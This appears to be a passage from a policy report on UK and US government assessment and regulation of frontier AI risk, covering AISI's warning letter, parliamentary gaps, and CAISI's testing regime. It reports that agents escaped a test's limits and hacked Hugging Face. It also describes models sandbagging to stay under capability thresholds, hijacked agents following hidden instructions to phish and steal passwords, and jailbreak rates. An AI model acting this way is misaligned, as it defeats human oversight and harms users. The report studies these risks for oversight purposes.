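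Near misses are the best substitute, as they are in aviation. Officials can count the incidents of summer 2026, but many happened during tests, with unusual instructions or with safeguards off. Officials would have to judge how often similar conditions occur in ordinary use, and how often an incident would become an emergency before somebody stopped it.

The assessment period is also a problem because loss of control might have no human attacker, which would put it under the five-year rule for non-malicious risks. Even at the slower rate of one doubling every 8 months, the time horizon would grow about 180-fold in five years, and extrapolating the trend that far is unreliable. The government shortened the period for deliberate attacks because those threats change quickly, and the same reasoning applies to AI whether or not anyone intends harm.

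Planners can prepare for the consequences of an emergency without settling these questions, but preventing one depends on its cause. The Cabinet Office says that the NSRA doesn't try to include every risk, and that its scenarios give planners a basis for handling consequences that many emergencies share. For example, a hospital without electricity needs a generator whether a storm or an AI agent caused the power cut. But the generator won't stop the agent from attacking another power station, and to decide how much to spend on preventing such attacks, someone has to estimate how likely they are.

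### Proposed remedies

AISI is improving its tests. It now runs models with several token limits and reports how performance changes between them, and it is adding active defences to its ranges. Adding defences may help risk assessors more, since it would give them some evidence of how much defences hinder a model, which they currently have to guess.

For loss of control, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that testers need to look inside models as well as observe their behaviour. Apollo tests models for deception, so it would benefit from this access, but the argument is sound, since a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may look the same from the outside as one that would behave well anyway. However, companies would have to share some of their most valuable secrets, and AISI cannot compel them to.

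**Structured expert judgement** is a way to estimate things that nobody can measure. Officials ask specialists separately for a range, let them compare their reasons and then ask again. Some versions give more weight to people who did well on questions with known answers. Scientists have used such methods for volcanoes and nuclear accidents.

The main objection is that AI provides few good practice questions. A person who predicts test scores well may be no better than anyone else at predicting disasters, and even test scores are hard to predict. Geo News reported that AI minister Kanishka Narayan said Zero Energy had not been expected to fall until 2027. Experts who have read the same few reports may also agree and still be wrong. The method would still be better than an unrecorded conversation between officials, because it shows how much the experts disagree and lets others check their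 estimates later.

With **risk thresholds**, a government decides in advance how high the estimated probability of a given level of harm can get before it has to act. For example, it might have to act if the estimated chance of a catastrophic scenario within two years passes 1%. Deciding in advance makes it harder for ministers to wait until a popular new model has created a risk and then call that risk acceptable.

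But the threshold is only as reliable as the estimate. In the worked example, uncertainty about the number of attempts could move the likelihood from 2% to 55% for the same AI model. Officials who did not want to trigger the threshold could lower their secret estimate of attempts without outsiders knowing.

A **capability threshold** relies on a test result instead. Ministers might have to act once a model can break into a defended practice network without help. Outsiders can check a test result more easily, and it doesn't require a guess about attackers. But the threshold can trigger costly action even when nobody wants to carry out the attack, and a model that detects the test could stay below the threshold by deliberately underperforming.

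The two kinds of threshold work better together. Officials can use a rough risk estimate to choose which test result should worry them, then act on that result without debating likelihood again each time. The Cabinet Office could make the first step easier to check by publishing a table like the one in the worked example, showing a range of possible attempts without revealing which row the intelligence agencies believe.

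## The Institute's November 2026 warning and who could act on it

On Sunday 29 November 2026, the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI) warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham by letter that AI might soon advance faster than people could control it. He read parts of the letter to MPs the next day and announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. The committee can make government departments prepare, but it can't make an AI company hand over a model or stop using one, because Parliament has not given ministers that power.

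### Three days in November

The week before the letter, a cyber attack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offline. On Saturday 28 November, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Sir Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind. He asked them what they were seeing in their research and how worried they were about the pace of progress, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

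De Zoete and Burnikell, AISI's directors, sent their four-page letter on the Sunday. On Monday afternoon Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of MPs who chair other Commons committees, which questions the Prime Minister a few times a year. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked how Britain would defend itself against AI-enabled attacks and against AI systems that were advancing faster than people could make them safe. Burnham replied that he wanted the day to start a new conversation about AI, and quoted two passages from the letter. Byrne published a transcript of the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

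His office put the whole letter online that afternoon. That evening it published a second, shorter letter from Burnham to the MPs, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

Burnham had probably heard the substance before Sunday. His office said he had talked to AISI "over recent days", and AISI had an explanatory article ready to publish on Monday. The directors may have written the letter partly so that he could release it.

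### What the directors told him

The directors wrote mainly about using AI to build AI. They said companies were already doing this for their next models and that there was evidence that it had sped up development. In the passage Burnham read out, they called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement, which is called recursive self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, quoted the directors' view that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months".

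The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published that Monday, explains the mechanism. AI agents at the companies now write and run code, repair research systems and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. More capable AI can do more of this research, which can in turn produce more capable AI. AISI stressed that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

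This matters for risk assessment because officials could miss several generations of models in the 11 months between one National Risk Register and the next. In a hypothetical case where a company needs six months to build a new generation, and each generation halves the time needed for the next, four generations would take just over 11 months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75), compared with two years at a constant pace.

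If each generation cuts the time by only 10%, the second would arrive about 18 days early, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary variation in release dates. A feedback loop can therefore exist before anyone can detect it. The directors made a similar point to Burnham, writing that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way", according to Self's article *Burnham* (Politics.co.uk, 2026).

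The Institute also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Its overall conclusion, about which it remained highly uncertain, was that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

The letter also covered hacking. The directors described how quickly AI was learning to complete longer cyber tasks, according to Woollacott (2026) in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. These figures were less new, because AISI had published the trend in May and Narayan, the AI minister, had described it to Parliament in September.

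The warning about AI research is harder for outsiders to check, because most of the evidence is inside the companies. AISI's primer sets out what information would help governments keep track, which implies that they do not yet have all of it. A warning that proof may come too late is also hard to dispute, and a government could use it to justify almost anything. The best response is to collect better evidence early, such as how much of a company's research its AI systems do and how much time this saves.

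### What Burnham announced

The AI Cabinet Committee is the most important change inside government. Cabinet committees settle disputes between departments and their decisions bind ministers, so this one could name a lead department for loss of control at a single meeting. Its published purpose is to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely, which means it will have to weigh growth against caution. The Prime Minister's Office did not name its other members or explain how it would work with the existing ministerial committee on resilience.

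Burnham's international plan is a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he hopes to agree while Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He proposed four principles for it:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public know about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
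- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

A law could require the middle two. The first is closer to a wish, because AISI had just told Burnham that nobody could show that existing techniques would keep much more capable systems under control.

The G20 leaders do not meet under the British presidency until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

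The Budget had also provided £500 million for testing advanced AI, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much of this would go to AISI, whose annual budget is £66 million. Most of these items are defences against attack, which are useful whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI agent that nobody can stop.

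Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the DWP attack and a rapid review of cyber defences in every department. His office said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were continuing.

### A letter instead of a risk rating

The Prime Minister's Office did not mention the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the National Risk Register or the government's AI risk register in its announcement. Officials could have revised an entry in the classified NSRA without making it public. But the public record shows the warning going from AISI to the Prime Minister and then to Parliament, and the officials who compare national emergencies do not appear in it.

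The direct route was far faster than an expert panel's review of an NSRA entry would have been. The July 2026 reorganisation had moved AISI into the Prime Minister's own part of government, and its directors got his attention, a public hearing and a new Cabinet committee within about a day. A letter can also describe a risk that does not fit the NSRA's format, such as a change in the speed of research.

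But the letter's effect depended heavily on who read it and when. AISI had warned of loss of control before. In a Lords exchange in January, which Westminster Brief reproduced, a peer quoted AISI's view that the worst case could be "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". A minister replied by describing the existing system of regulators. By November there was a new Prime Minister, companies were using AI for more of their research, and a government department had just suffered a serious attack.

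Burnham also told MPs that there had been more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. According to Woollacott, the comparison was based on attacks reported to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It is difficult to interpret without the underlying numbers, and victims are more likely to report AI's involvement once they have learned to look for it.

If the directors' finding had become an NSRA entry, a lead department would have had to plan for it, even under a Prime Minister with no interest in AI, and officials would have had to estimate its likelihood. "Highly uncertain" is an honest description of what the directors know, but it could mean a 1% chance or a 40% chance, which are two levels apart on the government's five-point scale. Structured expert judgement would give planners a range instead of a single belief, and the government could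 ask for it now.

The NCSC's warning is closer to the form that planners need. According to The Straits Times, the NCSC has said that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on critical national infrastructure in the next two years, the same period that officials use to rate deliberate attacks. But advice to be prepared does not specify how likely an attack is.

### Who had the power to act

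The companies could act most directly on the directors' warning, by slowing their use of AI in research or by spending more on safety first. Burnham could ask them to do either, and could make departments prepare for the consequences.

The government's position in January was that existing expert regulators would deal with AI, informed by AISI's findings. This is sensible for many uses. If a bank uses an unreliable model to approve loans, a financial regulator already understands the bank and has power over it. But a company that uses AI to design its next model has no customer for that model yet, and it is hard to see which British regulator would be responsible. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights in September, found that even for ordinary uses, many regulators dealt with some AI harms but no single body coordinated them, so some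 people would suffer harm and get no redress.

Byrne's committee examined advanced AI more directly. It opened an inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from four AI companies, and finally from AISI and senior officials. The day before, Narayan had promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Byrne said afterwards that officials had admitted the government had still not decided how or when to act, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

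The inquiry's first report came out on 18 November, 11 days before the AISI letter. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The table lists each gap beside the closest step ministers announced in October or November.

| Gap | Closest government step |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm and no risk thresholds | None in the 30 November announcement |
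| No statutory power to get access to models | An offer of voluntary testing by AISI |
| No independent verification of safety claims | A G20 principle; promised support for British work on verification |
| Too few controls on training, containment and use inside companies | A G20 principle that people can step in |
| No requirement for safety evidence before release | A request that companies not release systems they can't control |
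| No mandatory incident reporting | A study of how to report AI incidents and near misses |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | None in the 30 November announcement |
| Too few safeguards for irreversible release | A G20 principle on keeping AI from "bad actors" |
| Inadequate liability and redress | None in the 30 November announcement |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | None in the 30 November announcement |

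None of the steps in the table places a legal duty on an AI developer.

#### Risk thresholds

The committee put thresholds first, and closing several of the other gaps depends on them. Without thresholds, a minister with the power to halt a model would have to decide what level of danger justified a halt with the company's lawyers already involved. A company with a duty to report incidents would not know which ones to report.

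MPs on the committee argued that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. The November letter shows why leaving this undecided is a problem. AISI's directors told the Prime Minister that control might fall behind capability, but ministers had not said publicly in advance what level of evidence would make them act or what they would do.

#### Access to models

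The committee pointed out that AISI's voluntary agreements with developers do not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

Disagreements between AISI and companies about risk get less attention than AISI's access to models, and may matter more. If AISI found that an expert could break a model's protections against biological misuse in ten minutes, and the company replied that very few such experts would want to, the company would still decide whether to release the model. A law guaranteeing access would give AISI its result sooner but wouldn't change who makes that decision.

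An access law that covered only models about to go on sale could also miss the activity that worried AISI's directors, because a company could use a more capable model privately for months to do research. Testers would need access to those internal models and to records of what the company used them for.

#### Incident reporting

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In September the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In November Byrne's committee listed the absence of mandatory reporting as a gap.

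Compulsory reports would also give the officials who rate national emergencies a better count of near misses. They would still need to know how much people use the systems, because 20 near misses in a million agent tasks would be a rate a hundred times higher than 20 in a hundred million.

Companies can report only what they notice, so the most careful company might appear to have the worst record. A duty to report without some protection for honest mistakes could encourage companies to monitor less.

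#### The power to halt a model

A British minister with a halting power could stop a company from selling a model in Britain. That might be enough for a closed model with a dangerous flaw, but not for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The committee therefore treated irreversible release as a separate problem and noted that Chinese developers were producing more and more open-weight models.

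Stopping sales would also not stop a company from using its own model for research, which is the activity AISI warned about in its letter. The committee separately identified a gap in controls inside companies, which fits that warning better. But the firms that build most of the leading models have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could regulate work that happens in Britain but would need other governments' help with the rest.

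Halting a widely used model could itself cause an emergency. Hospitals or banks that relied on it would need a replacement at short notice. Any department given this power would have to know who was using each model and how long they could manage without it.

### Testing and regulating as separate jobs

The committee's first argument for separating regulation from AISI is accountability. AISI's scientists can measure how well a model hacks, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept in return for cheaper software or better medicine. MPs wanted elected ministers to answer for that choice.

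The committee also wanted to protect the voluntary cooperation and access to talent that have made AISI's work possible. A company may be more willing to show AISI an unfinished model, and to admit that its safeguards are weak, if AISI can't fine it. The power to fine would give the company a reason to send lawyers to meetings and put as little as possible in writing. Some researchers who enjoy trying to break AI systems might also be less keen to work on enforcement notices.

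Another argument against making AISI the regulator is that, in August, it would have had to investigate itself over the cyber test that affected outsiders. An evaluator with regulatory powers might also be slow to admit that it had missed a danger in a model it had allowed onto the market.

Creating a regulator separate from AISI would have drawbacks. The regulator would compete with AISI for the same small group of technical experts, and if it failed to hire them, it would depend on AISI's results anyway. Companies would soon realise that whatever they showed AISI could reach the regulator, and might become less open even though AISI had no power to punish them. The European Union has given testing powers to a regulator, so combining testing and regulation is at least possible.

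If companies cooperate with AISI mainly because it has no power over them, a regulator that uses its test results could put that cooperation at risk. But AISI has found dozens of weaknesses for OpenAI and Anthropic to fix, which suggests that companies cooperate in large part because the tests are useful. That would give them a good reason to continue even if a regulator used the results.

A reasonable arrangement would be a small regulator that can order a company to give AISI access and can act on the results, while AISI keeps to testing and research. The regulator would need enough technical staff of its own to disagree with AISI.

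### Whether to legislate now

In a House of Lords debate on 4 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one peer attributed the government's caution to a fear of impeding growth. The peer said ministers pointed to Europe, where regulation had damaged innovation. The peer did not think this justified inaction, and noted that the government was already legislating on cyber security across many industries.

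Byrne's committee made growth part of its case for regulation. It cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth, worth up to £38 billion in extra output each year. The committee argued that people and businesses will adopt AI only if they trust it, and that recent incidents had damaged that trust.

This is plausible, but the OECD figures are about AI's potential to raise productivity. They don't show that regulation would increase adoption, or by how much. The opposite claim, that rules would drive developers away, has a similar weakness when it rests on a general comparison with Europe. Requiring a handful of very large companies to report serious incidents would cost much less than licensing every business that uses a chatbot.

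A better argument for waiting is that a detailed law could be out of date before it took effect. If Parliament had written a particular hacking test into law a year ago, models might have passed it already. The committee accepted that regulation would have to become more flexible. Parliament could, for example, set the powers and duties in law and let ministers update the technical tests.

The committee thought new rules for developers would not be enough by themselves, so it also proposed a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm, and an international convention. A general duty would help with dangers nobody had foreseen, although a regulator or court would still have to decide what precautions were reasonable. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had reached a similar view on liability. It said developers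 could too easily pass responsibility to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to spot the risks.

If AISI's directors are right that clear evidence may come late, waiting for it is a poor plan. Powers to get access and to require incident reports are the easiest to defend now, because they would produce some of the missing evidence and ministers would lose little if the danger proved smaller than expected. A power to halt a model needs more care, but Parliament could create it long before any minister had to use it.

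### The October plans and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

On 12 October, before the committee's report and the letter, the Cabinet Office announced plans for a kind of emergency that no one had been responsible for under earlier arrangements. The NCSC and AISI were to work out how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents. Officials expected that a major incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies they normally plan for.

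They would also look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, and explore ways to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The aim was to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks, including loss of control. This was a change from the July register, where loss of control was not among the new risks.

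The announcement was most concrete about defence. In two pilots, the government had used advanced AI to help find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in its own systems, and it planned to extend the programme.

The rest was mostly a promise to study the subject. The Cabinet Office said it would settle the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the organisations that would have to carry out the measures. It did not name a lead department for an AI agent emergency. The NCSC and AISI can design a response, but the lead department rule requires a ministry to be accountable for it.

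By 30 November the government had said more about the bill in general but little about the AI measures. The bill would cover essential services, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. They would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and could face larger fines for inadequate precautions. The Prime Minister's Office promised one amendment, committing ministers to review whether the bill should also cover government services. The office did not mention the October ideas on near misses or loss of control.

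As described, the bill would fill only part of the gap in incident reporting. A hospital would have to report an attack by an AI agent, but it is much less clear that the agent's developer would have to report losing control of it, particularly if the developer was in California and the victim was a company like Hugging Face. The deadline may also be too long for AI incidents, since an attack as quick as GPT-6.2 Astra's five-hour success in AISI's Zero Energy test would be over well before the first report was due.

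Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which leaves wider legislation possible. In his October speech, he compared the present to 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. By that reasoning, AI needs inspectors with legal powers as well as good scientists, but he did not announce any such inspectors.

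Governments normally have two months to reply to a select committee, so a reply to *Guardrails for growth* would be due in mid-January 2027. Byrne thought that Burnham had already taken up many of the report's principles on 30 November. Their principles do overlap on incident reporting and independent checks, but the committee wanted domestic law, while Burnham presented his principles as the basis for an international agreement. The government is due to publish its National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December, before the reply is due, and the plan would be a natural place to say who will lead the response to an incident involving AI agents.

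## United States: a catastrophic-risk law, a testing centre and the security agencies

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and its disaster agency, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), to assess catastrophic risk. Neither tests frontier models. A small centre in the Commerce Department does, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, also tests them for hacking ability.

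The Act requires DHS to work with the official who runs the testing centre's parent agency, so test results can inform the assessment. This seems to have made little difference so far. The only assessment came out in October 2024, when the government had barely begun testing models, and the next is not due until December 2033.

### What the 2022 Act requires

Senators had put the Act into an amendment to the annual defence bill by 11 October 2022, according to the Congressional Record (2022), and it became law that December. Most emergency law covers hazards that governments already know how to classify, such as hurricanes and industrial accidents. The Act covers a broader and much less familiar set of threats, according to PolicyRisk's summary of it, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management*.

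The homeland security secretary and FEMA's administrator must coordinate the assessment with senior representatives of many officials, from the national security adviser to the head of NASA. The list in the US Code includes the under secretary of commerce who runs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency. The AI testing centre is part of NIST.

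The secretary then reports to four congressional committees, two for homeland security and infrastructure and two for the armed forces. The US Code required the first report within a year and requires later ones every ten years. Different committees oversee NIST, so the assessment does not go to the members of Congress who know most about AI testing.

The Act calls for expert estimates of the risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years. British officials look only two or five years ahead. A longer period makes it easier to include an AI danger that nobody expects this year, though any estimate that far ahead will be very rough.

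The assessment covers AI partly because DHS chose to include it. AEI, a Washington think tank, lists AI among six subjects Congress wanted the assessors to cover, but the Act's examples mention only "emerging technologies", so DHS could focus on a different technology next time.

The Act is also weak on intelligence, because the people who know most about who might misuse AI have no guaranteed part in the assessment. An earlier version of the bill would have set up a committee that included the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. The U.S. Congress struck out that version, and the final list of officials does not name the director. DHS could easily fix this, since it can invite anyone it thinks appropriate.

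Besides a report, Congress wanted a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe and a national exercise to test it. *Senate Report 117-254*, on the earlier bill, describes both, and the final Act kept them. They would be useful whatever caused the disaster, including AI, but the Act doesn't give DHS authority over AI developers or require anyone to make an AI catastrophe less likely.

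### What RAND's assessment did on AI

DHS's science directorate and FEMA asked for help from a research centre that the policy research organisation RAND runs for the department. RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* introduced the results on 31 October 2024, ten months after the first report to Congress was due. The researchers covered AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

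The researchers relied mainly on published studies. For each threat, they assessed how it could cause harm, how likely and severe that harm might be, how good the evidence was, and what might change over the next decade. They concluded that overall global catastrophic risk had been increasing.

On AI, they started with weaknesses in the technology, such as its openness to deliberate attack and the difficulty of finding and correcting its errors. They then worked through several ways it could contribute to a catastrophe:

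- by making nuclear war more likely
- by making pandemics more likely or more severe
- through environmental damage
- by disrupting governments, economies and essential services
- through "global human disempowerment", in which people lose the ability to direct their own future

Most of the list presents AI as making other disasters worse, much as Britain's National Risk Register does. The exception is disempowerment, which is close to loss of control, a risk that none of the new British entries covers.

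RAND's researchers could describe these routes much better than they could estimate their likelihood. Astronomers can count asteroids and geologists can date eruptions, but nobody had a comparable record for AI. Congress had asked for estimates where they were feasible, but the AI chapter would have been little help to an official dividing a budget between asteroids and AI.

RAND's assessment also predates nearly all the government's own evidence on frontier models. RAND finished it a few weeks before Britain and the United States published their first joint test of an unreleased model in November 2024.

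There appears to have been no public update since. The Act requires one at least every ten years, which is sensible for supervolcanoes but too slow for AI. DHS could revise the AI chapter every year without new legislation, though it might need more funding from Congress.

In related work done on their own initiative, RAND researchers Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts about the most promising ways to prevent AI-assisted cyber attacks, biological attacks and loss of human control. Their study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, used the Delphi method, a form of structured expert judgement. DHS could use the same method to get likelihood estimates for its own report.

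### The testing centre and its agreements

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, which is not a regulator. In August 2024 the institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Six months later the new Trump administration was cutting staff across the government. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST's probationary employees, mostly recent hires, expected to be fired, and that the cuts would gut the institute.

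In June 2025, four months after Britain renamed its own institute, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and research on commercial AI.

CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified tests of risks to national security, particularly hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. It also compares American models with foreign ones and looks for hidden flaws and foreign influence in them. Abroad, it is supposed to defend American companies against regulation that the US government considers burdensome. CAISI has an obvious conflict of interest because it both tests the industry's products and promotes the industry, although the NIST scientists who run the tests have a long tradition of careful measurement.

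NIST has said that the tests concentrate on "demonstrable" risks. That rule suits a laboratory, where a scientist can measure whether a model finds a software flaw, but it is a poor way to choose what goes into a catastrophic risk assessment, which has to include things that have never happened. The three risks that NIST named do not include loss of control.

In May 2026 CAISI reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to match the administration's priorities. CAISI can test these companies' models before release and do research with them. The agreements are voluntary, so a developer can withdraw.

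#### TRAINS

Much of the expertise that CAISI needs is in other departments. In November 2024 its predecessor set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which CAISI leads. The members come from:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- DHS, including its cyber agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)
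- the National Institutes of Health, part of the health department

A chemist from a national laboratory can judge whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work, which a computer scientist at NIST probably can't. The taskforce also addresses a problem that Britain has, because the people who test models work with some of the people who would have to deal with the consequences.

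However, TRAINS does not turn its results into a national risk rating, and the government did not name FEMA as a member when it announced the taskforce. Outsiders can't tell whether DHS's taskforce members pass anything on to colleagues who work on catastrophic risk.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared R1, R1-0528 (a later version of R1) and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including public tests and private ones it had built with universities and other agencies. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so CAISI didn't need the company's permission.

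| What CAISI compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance on 13 benchmarks |
| Agent hijacking | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models |
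| Chinese government narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading ones |

In the hijacking tests, CAISI gave AI agents ordinary tasks and hid hostile instructions in the material the agents had to read. In a simulation, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or stole passwords. In the jailbreaking tests, CAISI used a common, publicly known kind of attack.

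The security results are the most useful for risk assessment. A company that lets DeepSeek's model handle its email takes on a security risk that doesn't depend on how capable the model is. The jailbreaking result is harder to interpret, because a model can answer a malicious request and still give useless advice. To estimate the danger, officials would need to know how good those answers were.

Supporters of open models objected that CAISI had presented ordinary features of open-weight AI as a foreign threat. They had a point, because the company behind a closed model can add filters and watch for suspicious users, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Only one of the four American models, gpt-oss, was open-weight, so much of the comparison was between open and closed models as well as between two countries. The weaknesses can still harm someone who uses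 DeepSeek's model unmodified.

The politics made the results harder to trust. Lutnick announced that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Outsiders could not repeat the whole evaluation because some benchmarks were private, and the tests of price and political narratives had little to do with catastrophic risk. These problems do not show that the numbers were wrong, but the evaluation would have been more convincing if CAISI had published equally detailed results on the weaknesses of American models.

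### How the security agencies divide the work

The current division of labour mostly dates from October 2024, when President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. Biden made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for AI developers and put it in charge of unclassified tests. He assigned classified tests of AI's hacking abilities to the NSA, and classified tests of nuclear and radiological risks to the Energy Department. Several agencies shared the work of assessing risks from chemical and biological weapons.

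Much of that arrangement survives in practice. CAISI inherited the institute's role as the contact for industry, and President Trump's order of June 2026 again assigned the classified hacking tests to the NSA, although it does not mention the memorandum. The main loss was the requirement in Biden's executive order of October 2023 that companies training the largest models report to the government on their safety tests. Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office.

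| Body | Main part in AI risk | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| DHS and FEMA | Assess catastrophic risks and plan for the consequences | They do not test frontier models |
| CISA | Directs the cyber defence of civilian agencies and helps essential services | No authority over AI developers |
| CAISI | Unclassified tests and agreements with developers | Developers can refuse |
| NSA | Classified tests of hacking | Its formal role in the 2026 order covers only hacking |
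| Energy Department laboratories | Nuclear expertise, secure sites and supercomputers | The department also promotes AI for science |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Combines intelligence about possible attackers | The 2022 Act does not guarantee it a role |
| National Security Council | Coordinates departments and takes disputes to the President | It has no laboratory of its own |

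The NSA is a natural choice for hacking tests because it employs many of the government's best hackers. It also breaks into foreign computer systems, so if an AI model discovers a software flaw, the NSA can either tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret and use it against an adversary. The government has a process for deciding between these options, but the public rarely sees the results.

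The Energy Department's laboratories designed America's nuclear weapons, so their staff can test a model with questions that a private company could not legally write. Their experience with dangerous secrets is useful beyond nuclear matters too. At the same time, the department is central to the Genesis Mission, which brings together 15 agencies to speed up science with AI, according to the government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*.

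### The June 2026 order

In early May 2026 the administration was considering whether to require government clearance before the release of new models. It had decided against this by the time Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or permit for a new model.

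The order sets up a voluntary process with several steps:

1. The NSA, the Treasury and CISA develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability, in consultation with NIST and others.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is powerful enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
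4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as those running essential services can repair their systems early.

An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days of access, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, while some people in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests but probably too short to design new ones if a model does something unexpected, since Britain's AISI needed five months to prepare its hardest cyber test.

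The order's defensive measures are sensible. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and the operators of essential services can share newly found software flaws and decide which to fix first. It also directs DHS to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. Software updates and security tools are more useful to small operators like these than a classified benchmark.

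But hacking is the only ability that makes a model "covered". A model that could help someone release a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. CAISI's agreements cover biology and chemistry, so the government might still test such a model, but the NSA's formal process would not apply. The order doesn't mention loss of control, although an agent would probably need some hacking skill to escape human oversight.

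NIST has only a consulting role in the benchmark. BGR found that officials added the commerce secretary to the consultation list after the May draft. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, expected the government to build on CAISI's existing tests anyway because CAISI had so much of the expertise. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* noted that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's 2023 order, so Trump has brought back part of what he rescinded, though not the compulsory reporting.

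The government finished the framework in early August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There are good reasons to hide the test questions, but it is much harder to see why the public shouldn't know what companies have agreed to do, or what happens when a model turns out to be dangerous.

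The White House cyber office that helped design the framework also interrupted AISI's access to new American models in September.

### CAISI's leadership, money and silence

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns left within days of his appointment in April 2026. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, cited a Washington Post report that officials had asked him to resign. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Commerce Department confirmed his departure to CyberScoop without explaining it. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since run CAISI as well.

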